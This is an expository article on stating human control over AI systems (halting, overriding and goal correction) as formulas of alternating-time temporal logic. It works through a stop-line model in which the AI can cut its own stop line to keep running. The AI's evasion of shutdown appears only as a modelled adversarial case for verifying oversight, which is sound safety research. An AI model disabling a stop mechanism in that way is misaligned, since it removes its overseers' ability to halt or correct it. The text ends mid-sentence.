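# Stating human control over AI systems as coalition-ability properties

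## Background: players, strategies and the ability to guarantee an outcome

Human control over an AI system usually means that people can halt the system, override a particular action, and correct its goal. Versions of these abilities appear throughout the safety literature. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists interruptibility and human oversight among ten principles for managing AI agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) returns to a list that Nate Soares and colleagues drew up in 2015 for "corrigible" agents, meaning AI systems disposed to accept and assist correction. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair safety measures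 such as shutdown buttons when they break, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system as the system evolves.

Most of that list describes how the AI behaves. The last item also mentions an ability that people have, and abilities are hard to test. An engineer can watch a system shut down on request a hundred times, but the claim that operators *can* shut it down also covers requests nobody has made yet and everything the system might do before then. Can anyone state "humans can always halt, override or correct the AI" precisely enough to check it?

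Since 1997, computer scientists have had a formal language, alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), for stating what a group of agents can guarantee whatever the other agents do. ATL extends ordinary temporal logic, so this section explains ordinary temporal logic first.

### States, paths and time

Temporal logic treats a system as something that passes through states. A state is a snapshot of the system at one moment, in as much detail as the modeller cares to include. A path is an infinite sequence of states, one for each step of time. A simple proposition p, such as "the system is off", is true or false in a state. Temporal operators turn propositions into claims about a path:

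- X p: p holds in the next state.
- F p: p holds now or at some later time.
- G p: p holds now and always.
- p U q: q holds now or at some later time, and p holds at every step before that.

Only X and U are necessary, because F p is short for "true U p" and G p is short for ¬F¬p, where ¬ means "not".

The operators can be nested. Jamroga and Penczek's *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* uses the example of two robots that push a carriage between three positions, 0, 1 and 2. Suppose the carriage goes 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, repeating forever. F pos2 is true of this path, and so is GF pos2, because at every moment the carriage will visit position 2 again. FG pos0 is false because the carriage never stays in position 0 for good.

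The formulas so far belong to linear-time logic, which Pnueli proposed in 1977 for specifying programs that keep running and react to their surroundings. A system satisfies a linear-time formula if all its paths do. Linear-time logic therefore cannot express that an outcome is possible, so the branching-time logics of the 1980s added two quantifiers. ∀ means "on every path from here", and ∃ means "on some path from here". If the carriage starts in position 0 and can move or stay put, ∃F pos1 is true and ∀F pos1 is false, because on one path the carriage never moves.

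Formulas like these are precise enough for a program called a model checker, which takes a finite model and a formula and computes the states in which the formula is true. Hardware and software engineers have used model checkers for decades, and the method has since spread to AI agents. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes temporal logic as the dominant specification language for verifying agents built on large language models. It also cautions that standard temporal logics give yes-or-no answers, while the safety of an agent that behaves randomly is a matter of probability.

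The requirement "people can halt the system" falls somewhere between "every path" and "some path", and branching-time logic has no quantifier between the two. The formula ∀F halted is too strong, because it means that the system eventually halts whatever anybody does, so nobody could keep it running. ∃F halted is too weak, since it is true even if no stop button works and the only path to a halt is one on which the AI switches itself off unasked.

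### Open systems and the origin of ATL

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman filled that gap in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002; first version presented at a conference in 1997), for reasons unrelated to AI safety. They were concerned with open systems, whose behaviour depends partly on what their environment does, whereas a closed system's state completely determines its behaviour. Almost any component of a larger machine is open in this sense.

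An open system makes some choices itself, and its environment makes the rest. So besides asking whether all paths satisfy a property or whether some path does, we can ask whether the system can make its choices so that the property holds whatever the environment chooses.

Researchers had already encountered this question in several fields. In supervisory control, which Ramadge and Wonham studied in 1989, a controller can choose some of a machine's transitions but not others, and the engineer wants a controller that always keeps the machine within a set of safe states. In program synthesis, the task is to construct a program that meets its specification on every possible input. Researchers in these fields kept the existing formulas but reinterpreted them for each problem. Alur and colleagues instead represent the game in the formula itself, writing ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ in front of a temporal claim to mean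 that the players in the set A can force the claim to come true. The supervisory control problem then becomes a single formula, ⟨⟨control⟩⟩G safe.

One of their examples is a protocol for sharing memory between processors, designed to rule out deadlock, a state in which some processor *a* can never again reach a memory cell. In branching-time logic, the requirement was ∀G(∃F read ∧ ∃F write), where ∧ means "and". This guarantees only that all the processors could cooperate so that *a* eventually reads and writes. The ATL version, ∀G(⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F write), guarantees that *a* can get access whatever the other processors do. Alur and colleagues call the first "collaborative possibility" and the second "adversarial possibility". A stop button that works only if the AI cooperates provides collaborative possibility, which is less than most people want from a stop button.

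### Concurrent game structures

ATL formulas are true or false in a particular kind of model, the concurrent game structure. It consists of

- a finite set of players;
- a finite set of states;
- a finite set of propositions, and for each state a label that lists the propositions true there;
- for each player in each state, at least one available move;
- a transition function δ, which takes a state and one move from every player and returns the next state.

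All players move at once at every step. The current state and their combined moves fully determine the next state, with no element of chance. The modeller can include doing nothing as a move. Turn-based games are a special case in which, in each state, only one player has more than one move.

Alur and colleagues use "player" as a technical term for any component of a system, and for the environment. Their examples include a train, a railway gate controller and a process that sets a Boolean variable. Modelling an AI system as a player only means leaving its behaviour open at certain points. It requires no assumption about whether the system wants anything.

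### Strategies and the truth condition

A strategy for a player is a function that maps every possible finite history of states, including histories that will never happen, to a move available in the last state. A coalition A is a set of players who choose their strategies together, and a joint strategy s_A contains one strategy for each member.

Fix a state q and a joint strategy s_A. At each step the members of A make the moves that their strategies prescribe, and everybody else makes any available moves at all. The infinite paths that can arise in this way form the set out(q, s_A), the paths that the strategy allows. ATL's central definition, with ψ standing for a temporal claim, is then short:

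> ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true in state q if and only if there is a joint strategy s_A such that every path in out(q, s_A) satisfies ψ.

The order "there is … such that every …" means that the coalition needs one strategy that works against everything the others might do. It is not enough to have a successful reply to each thing they might do if choosing the right reply requires knowing in advance what they will do.

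The condition is even simpler for claims about the next state, because only one round of moves matters. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X p is true in q if the members of A have moves in q such that, whatever moves the others make, p holds in the resulting state. This one-step fragment of ATL is called Coalition Logic. Wang (2026) uses it in *A Logic of Inability*, partly with AI safety in mind, reasoning that people can trust a containment mechanism when the contained system is *unable* to get round it.

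A railway crossing shows what the definition can do. In the model that Alur and colleagues give, a train asks to enter a gate, and a controller grants the request, refuses it or delays. One of the requirements they write down is

∀G(in gate → ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩X out of gate),

where → means "if … then". So from any reachable state with the train inside, the controller has a move that puts it outside one step later, whatever the train does. Another requirement is that whenever the train is outside without permission to enter, the controller can keep it outside. Put "AI agent" for "train" and "operator" for "controller" and these look very much like requirements for human oversight.

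The definition sets a worst-case standard, "surely winning" in Jamroga and Penczek's phrase, so a strategy fails if even one sequence of moves defeats it, however unlikely that sequence is. This partly answers the worry about randomness, because a guarantee against every move available to the AI doesn't require probabilities for those moves. However, ATL cannot distinguish a stop mechanism that fails once in a billion attempts from one that fails every time. The basic version of the logic also assumes that every player always knows the current state, which credits human operators with more knowledge than they are likely to have.

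Under this definition, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ can be true even if coalition A never acts to ensure ψ. Wang points out that a coalition may be able to ensure an outcome and still not choose the action that does so.

If ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X p is false, then for every choice of moves by A the others have some reply that prevents p. The reply may depend on A's moves, so the others need not have a single plan that always prevents p. Wang's example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails and p is true if the coins match. The first player cannot guarantee a match, and the second cannot guarantee a mismatch. Similarly, showing that humans cannot guarantee a halt does not show that the AI can guarantee it will stay running.

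Alur and colleagues note that in ATL, where each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ takes exactly one temporal operator, a coalition that has any winning strategy in a finite model has one that depends only on the current state. In the larger logic ATL*, which allows any combination of temporal operators after ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, a winning strategy may need memory. Jamroga and Penczek illustrate this with ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(X p ∧ XX¬p), which means that player a can make p true at the next step and false at the one after. Suppose p holds now, and a can either stay in the present state or leave for a state where p is false. Player a can succeed by staying once and then leaving, but a player without memory would have to make the same move both times.

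The basic operation in checking an ATL formula is to find every state from which A can force the next state to be in a given set. To evaluate ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p, the checker starts with the set of states where p holds, applies this operation, adds the states it finds to the set, and repeats until it finds no new ones. Alur and colleagues prove that model checking for ATL takes time proportional to the number of transitions in the model multiplied by the length of the formula. They warn that the number of states is typically exponential in the size of the description that engineers write.

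### From nobody to everybody

The two quantifiers of branching-time logic turn out to be the extreme cases of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩.

If the coalition A is the empty set ∅, no strategy restricts anything, so out(q, s_∅) contains every path from q. ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ψ is therefore true at q exactly when ψ holds on every path from q, which makes ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ the same as the path quantifier ∀. For example, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G p is the same formula as ∀G p, which means that p holds in every reachable state, whatever anyone does.

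If A contains all the players, their strategies together determine a single path. The players can produce any path this way, because their strategies can prescribe, after each initial segment of the path, the moves that lead to its next state. So ⟨⟨all players⟩⟩ψ is true exactly when ψ holds on some path, and ⟨⟨all players⟩⟩ is equivalent to the path quantifier ∃.

With two players, a human h and an AI a, the operators ⟨⟨h⟩⟩ and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ fall between those for the empty coalition and the coalition of both players. A coalition never loses an ability by gaining a member, so whatever h can guarantee alone, h and a can guarantee together. The converse fails. For example, if a stop button needs the AI's help to work, h and a can guarantee a stop together, but h can't guarantee one alone. When people ask for human control, they are asking for ⟨⟨h⟩⟩, which means the human can guarantee the outcome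 whatever the AI does.

### The stop-line model

From here on, we use a small example in which an AI system runs with a stop line attached, and a human operator can press a button at the end of the line. The model has two players, the operator h and the AI system a, and three states. In *linked*, the system is running and the stop line works. In *severed*, the system is running but the stop line does not work. In *off*, the system has stopped for good. The model's one proposition, "halted", is true only in *off*.

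| State | Human's move | AI's move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| linked | press | work | off |
| linked | press | cut | off |
| linked | wait | work | linked |
| linked | wait | cut | severed |
| severed | press or wait | work | severed |
| severed | press or wait | reconnect | linked |
| off | any | any | off |

The second row assumes that if the human presses in the same step as the AI cuts the line, the press takes effect. A modeller with slower hardware in mind might have made that row lead to severed instead.

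The formula ⟨⟨h⟩⟩X halted means "the human can make sure that the system is halted in the next state". We evaluate it first in the state linked, where the human can press or wait. If the human presses, the next state is off, whether the AI works or cuts. Halted is true in off, so pressing guarantees a halt. The definition requires only one such move, so the formula is true in linked. It is true even though waiting would not produce a halt, and even if the human will in fact wait forever.

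In severed, pressing the button has no effect on the next state. If the human presses it and the AI works, the system stays in severed, where halted is false, so pressing does not guarantee a halt. Waiting doesn't guarantee one either, and the human has no other moves, so ⟨⟨h⟩⟩X halted is false in severed. It is false even though the button is still on the desk and the operator is free to press it.

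## Writing halt, override and correct as formulas

Nobody seems to have published a formula stating that a person can halt an AI system, in ATL or in strategy logic, a later logic that names strategies with variables. We therefore wrote the formulas below from ATL's standard semantics.

The closest published work applies the same tools to other questions. *Towards Modelling and Verification of Social Explainable AI* (Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Sidoruk, 2023) uses ATL* to study AI modules that learn from local data and pass their models round a ring. The coalition in its formulas is an intruder. One formula means that the intruder can keep the quality of every module's model at or below some level k, so the designer hopes it is false. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) lists 30 temporal-logic properties for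 systems in which one AI agent delegates tasks to others. One of them, written ∃F reply, is that the system can always reach a state in which this agent replies to the user. That formula is true even if a reply requires every component to cooperate.

Most formal work on human control describes the AI's behaviour or incentives instead of what people can do. *Human Control* (2023) uses causal influence diagrams, graphs of how decisions and other variables affect each other. It requires an agent to follow the human's instructions fully and not to inappropriately influence the human's decision to disengage. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) looks for utilities that make an AI assistant corrigible in an off-switch game, where a human may want to switch it off.

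### From obedience to ability

A requirement on the AI's behaviour can still be part of an argument about ability. In Thornley's version of the shutdown problem, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses, the agent should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, and it should not try to prevent or cause the pressing. The obedience part needs only ordinary branching-time logic:

∀G(pressed → ∀X halted).

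This is true of a system whose button is locked in a room nobody can enter. To get an ability out of it, we have to add that the human can always press the button:

∀G⟨⟨h⟩⟩X pressed.

Together the two formulas imply that, from every reachable state, the human can halt the system within two steps. The human ensures that the button is down after one step, and the system is off after the next. Both formulas are needed because an AI system could defeat a stop button either by keeping people away from it or by ignoring it.

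Note also that ∀X halted requires more than a good record of obedience. The formula is false if the AI has any move that keeps it running after a press, even one it would never make. (Fixing the AI's policy in the model changes this.)

### A standing ability to halt

The combined requirement is simpler to state directly, without mentioning buttons. We call it the standing ability to halt:

∀G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted.

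The formula ∀G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted means that in every reachable state, the human has a strategy that ends in a halt. Without ∀G, the formula would cover only the present state. ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted is true in the state *linked* of the stop-line model because the human can press now, but it doesn't guarantee that the human can still force a halt later.

The formula ∀G∃F halted replaces the human's ability to bring about a halt with only the existence of a path to one. From *linked*, the system can reach all three states. The human can press in *linked*, and *off* is already halted. In *severed*, the AI can reconnect the line, and the human can then press. Every reachable state therefore has a path to a halt, so ∀G∃F halted is true, although the path from *severed* requires the AI's cooperation. This is the collaborative possibility that Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman illustrated with access to shared memory.

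The standing ability to halt is an adversarial possibility, and it is false here because the AI can cut the line while the human waits. In the severed state, the AI can keep working forever whatever the human does.

A model checker finds this mechanically, with the procedure that Alur and colleagues give for F. For ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted in the stop-line model, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Start with the states where "halted" is true: {off}.
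2. Add the states from which the human can force the system into off in one step. Pressing does this in linked, and nothing does it in severed. The set is now {off, linked}.
3. Add the states from which the human can force the system into {off, linked}. In severed the AI can reply to every human move by working, which leaves the system in severed. The set does not change, so the calculation stops.

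The method is called a fixed-point computation because its result is the smallest set Z that satisfies Z = halted ∨ ⟨⟨h⟩⟩X Z, where ∨ means "or". To evaluate the full formula, the checker then tests whether the system can leave {off, linked}. The system can leave through cut, so ∀G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted is false in linked.

Checking time grows linearly with the size of the model, but models can be large. The stop-line model has 12 transitions, counting two moves for each player in each of its three states, while a system described by 40 yes-or-no variables has about a trillion possible states. Symbolic checkers avoid listing these states by using compact logical descriptions of sets of states, and Alur and colleagues report one for ATL in a tool called MOCHA. With these descriptions, checking whether some joint move leads to a good state is a satisfiability problem. Checking whether a coalition can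 force a good state may require solving formulas with alternating "there is" and "for all", which is a harder class of problem as far as anyone knows.

The adversarial version has a practical advantage. Alur and colleagues point out that if a component can guarantee an outcome alone, it can still do so inside a larger system. That doesn't hold for ∃F, because the rest of the larger system may not supply the cooperation it relies on. So an engineer can verify a stop circuit separately and rely on the result in the full system, provided the model of the circuit's surroundings allowed for everything the other components might do.

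The standing ability differs from the claim that the AI cannot prevent a halt, which is ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩G¬halted. Suppose a system has two stop lines. At each step the human pulls one and the AI jams one, and the system halts if the human pulls the line that isn't jammed. As in matching pennies, the AI can't guarantee that it keeps running, but the human can't guarantee a halt either. The two claims coincide in turn-based models, but in models with simultaneous moves, a requirement for human control should use ⟨⟨h⟩⟩.

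### Halts that come too late or do not last

The formula ∀G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted sets no limit on how long the halt takes, but a finite model always has one, which we can find from the fixed-point computation. From a state added in the k-th round, the human can force a halt within k steps. Each round adds at least one state, so in a model with n states the halt comes within n − 1 steps, which is a weak guarantee if n is a trillion.

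The strictest alternative is ∀G⟨⟨h⟩⟩X halted, which requires the human to be able to halt the system at the very next step. Between the two is a deadline of k steps, and ATL can express one without any new operators. Write F≤k for "within k steps". Then

- ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F≤0 halted is just "halted";
- ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F≤k halted is "halted ∨ ⟨⟨h⟩⟩X(⟨⟨h⟩⟩F≤k−1 halted)".

With k = 2 this unfolds to halted ∨ ⟨⟨h⟩⟩X(halted ∨ ⟨⟨h⟩⟩X halted), and the requirement for every reachable state is ∀G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F≤k halted.

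The strict version, ∀G⟨⟨h⟩⟩X halted, also rules out a system that halts for one step and then restarts itself, which ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted allows. The strict version applies in halted states too, so the human must always be able to keep the system halted for another step. When an immediate halt is too strong a requirement, ∀G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F⟨⟨h⟩⟩G halted requires that the human can eventually halt the system and then keep it halted.

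A deadline in steps is still a poor substitute for what people care about, which is stopping the system before it does damage. *The Law of Stop* (2026), an analysis of the legal rules for interrupting AI agents, complains that the oversight duties in the EU AI Act do not specify what follows when a stop fails or comes too late. Suppose the stop signal needs two steps to take effect and the AI needs one step to make an irreversible transfer of money. The human can always force a halt, and can never force one in time. If the modeller adds a proposition "harm", the until operator makes the difference visible:

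∀G(¬harm → ⟨⟨h⟩⟩(¬harm U halted)).

From every reachable harm-free state, the human can bring about a halt with no harm on the way. This is false in the money example.

The formula still has gaps. Once harm is under way, the condition "¬harm" fails and the formula requires nothing, although people would presumably like to halt the system then more than ever. So it supplements the standing ability to halt and does not replace it. And p U q constrains only the steps *before* q holds, so harm that first appears in the halted state, or later, doesn't count. An aircraft whose autopilot halts in mid-air could pass. Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, as *The Law of Stop* quotes it, requires a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". We can approximate this by strengthening what comes after the U:

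∀G(¬harm → ⟨⟨h⟩⟩(¬harm U (halted ∧ ∀G ¬harm))).

Now the human must be able to reach a halt after which no harm can follow, whatever anyone does.

Ordinary ATL cannot express deadlines in seconds, because its steps have no fixed length. *On-The-Fly Symbolic Algorithm for Timed ATL with Abstractions* (2025) uses a version of ATL with clocks, in which a formula can express that a coalition has a strategy that guarantees one condition holds until another is reached within k time units. For example, ⟨⟨h⟩⟩(¬harm U≤k halted) means that h has a strategy that guarantees the system halts within k time units, with no harm before it does.

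### Keeping the ability while the system runs

The standing ability to halt requires that the human cannot lose control. One might settle for less and require only that the human can avoid losing it:

⟨⟨h⟩⟩G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted.

In the state `linked`, the human has a strategy that keeps the system, at every step, in a state from which the human could force a halt. This is true only because the human can press at once. After a press, the system stays in `off` forever, where the human can trivially force a halt. If the human waits even one step, the AI may cut the line.

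Whenever a halt is final, ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted is equivalent to ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted, even though the longer formula appears to guarantee something about the whole future. A human who can force a halt can follow the strategy that does so, and every state along the way is one from which the human can still force a halt.

The formula still has an established precedent in supervisory control. If "safe" is defined as "the human can force a halt", the formula is the controllability requirement, ⟨⟨control⟩⟩G safe, with the human as controller.

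Control theorists usually want the controller itself as well as a proof that one exists. Zhang, Zhu and Yang (2012), in *A Control Strategy Algorithm for Finite Alternating Transition Systems*, label each transition with a control input and a disturbance input. They look for an initial state and a control strategy under which every trajectory meets the specification, whatever the disturbances. For each control input, they collect the states it might lead to under different disturbances, then solve the resulting problem with an existing planning algorithm that handles uncertain outcomes. In our setting, the AI takes the place of the disturbance. Their specification language omits the next-step operator X, so it can express "no harm until the system halts" but not "halted at the next step".

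For ATL formulas, a winning strategy never needs memory, so it fits in a table with one move for each state. For ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted in the stop-line model, the only useful entry is the move "press" in the state "linked". Such a strategy is reasonable for an industrial controller, whose whole job is to intervene, but it is less useful to someone who bought an AI system to use it, because it switches the system off immediately.

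Control while running excludes that solution:

⟨⟨h⟩⟩G(¬halted ∧ ⟨⟨h⟩⟩X halted).

A formula of the form ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G can express that the human can let the system run forever and could halt it at any step. To evaluate it, the checker works in the other direction, starting with the states where the condition in brackets is true and removing those from which the human cannot force the system to stay in the set. The condition is true only in linked, so the set starts as {linked}. The human cannot keep the system there, because pressing moves it to off and waiting allows the AI to cut the line. Removing linked leaves the set empty, so the formula is false in every state. If we delete "cut" from the AI's moves, waiting always leads back to linked and the formula becomes true there.

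The results, starting from linked, are:

| Formula | With "cut" | Without "cut" |
|---|---|---|
| ∀G∃F halted | true | true |
| ∀G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted | false | true |
| ∀G⟨⟨h⟩⟩X halted | false | true |
| ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted | true | true |
| ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G(¬halted ∧ ⟨⟨h⟩⟩X halted) | false | true |

The formulas ∀G∃F halted and ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted are true in both columns. An engineer who checked only those two would not learn that the AI can disable the stop line.

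Control while running is too strong for some good designs, though. It requires the human to be able to keep the system running, so it is false if the AI can ever shut itself down. *The Law of Stop* argues that it is sometimes safest for the machine to stop itself and only then summon a person. For a machine like that, ∀G⟨⟨h⟩⟩X halted is the better requirement. A system that is permanently off also satisfies it, so we would add ∃G¬halted, which requires at least one path on which the system never halts.

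Deleting a move is an engineering change, and it may be impossible. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* instead proposes changing the AI's incentives by penalizing any first-round move that permanently removes future options. The AI may still have such a move, and the argument for safety is that the penalty outweighs any gain from making it. The penalty doesn't affect whether an ATL formula is true. As long as "cut" is available, ∀G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted is false, however large the penalty for cutting the line.

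We can also make the formula true by assumption. Alur and colleagues define a variant, Fair ATL, which ignores paths on which a player neglects some available choice forever. They use it for schedulers, which share out processor time and should not leave a process waiting forever. If we similarly assume that the AI never leaves the line cut forever, the human can press at every step until the AI reconnects it, so ∀G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted becomes true with "cut" still in the model. But the AI may take a million steps to reconnect the line, and the n − 1 bound no longer applies. The assumption is also much easier to defend for a scheduler than for an AI system that has just cut its own stop line.

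### Overriding an action

Halting is a blunt instrument, and often the human only wants to block one action. Let "proposed" be true when the AI has put forward an action and not yet carried it out, and let "done" be true in a state that the action has just produced. The basic override property is

∀G(proposed → ⟨⟨h⟩⟩X ¬done).

Whenever a proposal is pending, the human can make sure that the action does not happen at the next step. An AI system could respond by proposing it again, but the formula covers the new proposal too, so the human can go on refusing. What the formula misses is an action that the AI never proposed. For that we need a companion:

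∀G(¬proposed → ∀X ¬done).

If both formulas are true, the human can block the action forever. At each step, either a proposal is pending and the human can refuse it, or no proposal is pending and the action cannot happen next.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a model in which the companion formula is false by design. At each step the AI either plays (acts on its own) or asks. If it asks and the human chooses to oversee, a human-controlled process takes over. If it plays, the human cannot override it, because the project studies what would motivate an AI to defer to people, and outside enforcement would get in the way. An override formula restricted to actions the AI has asked about could therefore well be true in this model, even though the human cannot block the AI's other actions.

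In the railway crossing of Alur and colleagues, the controller's power to force the train out of the gate is an override property. The controller can also keep out a train that has no permission, but once it has given permission, it cannot act again until the train is inside. Until then, only the train has a choice, and it can either enter or give up its permission. A train that enters and then has to leave may have done no damage. An AI agent with permission to send an email or delete a database has the same freedom between approval and execution, but being able to intervene one step later is much less useful after an email is sent or a database is deleted. An override requirement for such a system should therefore count an approved action as still "proposed" until the AI carries it out.

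Another of their requirements concerns the decision itself. When the train requests entry, the controller can make sure that it eventually grants permission, and can equally make sure that it never does. The controller cannot force the train to enter, however. The corresponding requirement for an AI system gives the human complete control over approval,

∀G(proposed → (⟨⟨h⟩⟩X approved ∧ ⟨⟨h⟩⟩X ¬approved)),

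and leaves the AI free to withdraw a proposal that the human has approved.

Blocking an action does not determine what happens in its place, and the AI's second choice may be worse than its first. In the stronger form of override, the human picks the replacement. Given a finite list of replacement actions, let done_r mean that action r has just happened. The requirement is that for every r on the list,

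∀G(proposed → ⟨⟨h⟩⟩X done_r).

The position of ⟨⟨h⟩⟩ matters. With two replacements, ⟨⟨h⟩⟩X(done_1 ∨ done_2) means only that the human can ensure that one of them happens, and the AI may get to decide which. The human can choose between them only if ⟨⟨h⟩⟩X done_1 and ⟨⟨h⟩⟩X done_2 are both true. One of the replacements should probably be "do nothing", because otherwise the human can redirect the system but not restrain it.

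According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the oversight that the EU AI Act mandates includes the ability to intervene and to reverse, override or disregard the system's outputs. Reversal needs a separate formula because it starts after the action: ∀G(done → ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F restored), where "restored" marks the states in which the action's effects are gone. This formula is false for an irreversible action, which the human must instead be able to block in advance. Disregarding an output is the stronger form of override in a system that only gives advice. Whatever the system recommends, the human can still take any available action. The mandated oversight also includes remaining vigilant to overreliance and interpreting outputs correctly, but these concern what people notice and understand, which no formula about the next state can express.

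### Correcting a goal

Suppose the AI system can run with any goal on a finite list, and let goal_i be true in the states where it is running with goal i. The simplest form of correctability is

⟨⟨h⟩⟩F goal_i, for every i on the list.

From the present state, the human can ensure that the system has any goal the human chooses. The number of formulas grows with the list of possible goals, and the requirement doesn't cover corrections missing from that list. This matters for systems that take instructions in ordinary language, where the list would have to consist of rough categories.

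A system that adopts the new goal for one step and then goes back to the old one satisfies ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F goal_i. To require that the new goal stays, ATL* allows two temporal operators in a row:

⟨⟨h⟩⟩FG goal_i.

The human has a strategy under which, from some time on, the system always has goal i. Checking ATL* formulas takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, but that growth is in the length of the formula. Alur and colleagues show that for formulas of bounded size the time is polynomial in the size of the model, so checking a formula this short is manageable.

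Even so, it may not be what an overseer wants. Imagine a system that has accepted the new goal but can revert to the old one exactly once, at a time of its own choosing, after which the new goal is permanent. On every path the system ends up with the new goal for good, because it either reverts once and comes back or never reverts at all. So ⟨⟨h⟩⟩FG goal_i is true. But as long as the system hasn't used up its one reversion, the human cannot rely on the correction, and the system may wait forever. The ATL formula

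⟨⟨h⟩⟩F⟨⟨h⟩⟩G goal_i

rules this out, because the human must be able to reach a state from which the human can hold the goal in place. It is false of the system with one reversion. It is the stronger requirement, and it is also cheaper to check, since each ⟨⟨h⟩⟩ comes with a single temporal operator.

People make mistakes when they correct things, so the human should be able to change the goal again. It would be wrong to write "stays" as ∀G goal_i, since that would mean that nobody, the human included, could ever change it. Once a system is in such a state, ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F goal_j is false for every other goal j. With ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G the goal stays because the human keeps it there, and this is compatible with a later change of mind. The full requirement puts ∀G in front:

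∀G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F⟨⟨h⟩⟩G goal_i, for every i on the list.

In every reachable state, including states after earlier corrections, the human can give the system any goal on the list and ensure that the system keeps it. After installing goal 1, the human still has a strategy for installing goal 2, but using it means giving up the strategy that kept goal 1 in place.

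## Control that lasts: fixing and sharing strategies

In ATL, when one ability operator is nested inside another, every player may drop any strategy chosen outside the inner one, including players the inner operator doesn't mention. We usually want this for the human, who may change goals, but it is a strong assumption about the AI, and removing that assumption changes which systems count as controllable.

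Take the formula

⟨⟨a⟩⟩G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted.

The ATL formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted means that the AI (a) can keep the system in states where the human (h) could halt it whatever the AI does. The outer operator fixes a strategy for the AI, but that strategy determines only which states the system can reach. In each of those states, ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted requires a human strategy that works against every move the AI has, including moves the chosen strategy would never make. This is more demanding than what the formula can seem to say, which is that the AI can behave in such a way that the human can always halt it.

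In the stop-line model, this is true in *linked* because, if the AI always works, the system stays in *linked* or goes to *off*, and the human can force a halt from either state. It is false in *severed* because G includes the present moment, and an unconstrained AI can leave the line cut.

### Holding the AI to a known policy

Suppose we know the AI's policy is to cut the line whenever the system is linked and reconnect it whenever the system is severed. We can then delete all its other moves from the model, which leaves only the human's choices.

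| State | Human's move | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| linked | press | off |
| linked | wait | severed |
| severed | press or wait | linked |
| off | any | off |

The reduced model assumes that the AI will reconnect the line, so from *severed* the line comes back after one step whatever the human does. The human can then press, and the press takes effect even though the AI cuts the line in that same step. The human can therefore always halt the system within two steps, although under ATL the human has no such ability in *severed* in the full model.

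Once the AI's policy is fixed, the human's moves alone determine the path, so ⟨⟨h⟩⟩ and ∃ mean the same thing, and the difference between adversarial and collaborative possibility disappears. Any cooperation in the policy then counts as part of the human's ability.

*A Logic for Strategic Reasoning* (van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge, 2005) introduced CATL, a logic with an operator for such suppositions. C_a(σ, φ) means that if player a committed to the strategy named σ, φ would hold. If σ names the cut-and-reconnect policy, C_a(σ, ∀G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted) is true in every state of the stop-line model. Checking this takes little computation, because the checker deletes some moves and then evaluates an ordinary formula.

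### Irrevocable strategies and strategy contexts

A CATL formula has to name the AI's policy, so asking whether *any* policy would leave the human in control takes an ability operator whose strategies stay in force. *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies* (Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga, 2007) keeps ATL's formulas but changes their meaning. Once ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ fixes strategies for the coalition A, the checker evaluates the formula that follows in a model where A's members have only the moves those strategies prescribe. Under this reading, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted is true in *severed*, because the AI can commit to reconnecting.

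Ågotnes and colleagues give an example with a single agent who wants to be able to use a shared resource whenever she needs it. She can stay in the first state or leave it to use the resource, and after using it once she can never use it again. In ATL, she can guarantee that she is always able to get the resource at the next step. Her strategy is to stay in the first state forever, so she keeps the ability only by never using it. With irrevocable strategies, she cannot guarantee this, because once she is bound to stay, she can no longer leave. Ågotnes and colleagues compare ATL's strategies to intentions, which agents may revise, and irrevocable strategies to commitments. They think commitments fit controller synthesis well, because the controller is itself the strategy.

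A human overseer needs revocable strategies. If strategies are irrevocable, the formula for control while running, ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G(¬halted ∧ ⟨⟨h⟩⟩X halted), is false in every model, because a human held to a strategy that never halts the system cannot halt it. An operator who lets the system run while ready to stop it intends to let it run but is not bound to do so.

What we want, then, is a logic that can hold the AI to its strategy and leave the human free. Brihaye, Da Costa and colleagues (2009), in *ATL with Strategy Contexts and Bounded Memory*, proposed one in which ability operators do not "forget" the strategies that other players are executing. In the version that Laroussinie and Markey (2013) define in *Satisfiability of ATL with strategy contexts*, the checker carries along a list of strategies in force, called the context. Two operators change it:

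- ⟨·A·⟩ picks new strategies for the members of A, replaces any they had, and keeps everybody else's.
- ·⟩A⟨· deletes the strategies of the members of A, so that they may again do anything.

Now we can write both readings of the first formula:

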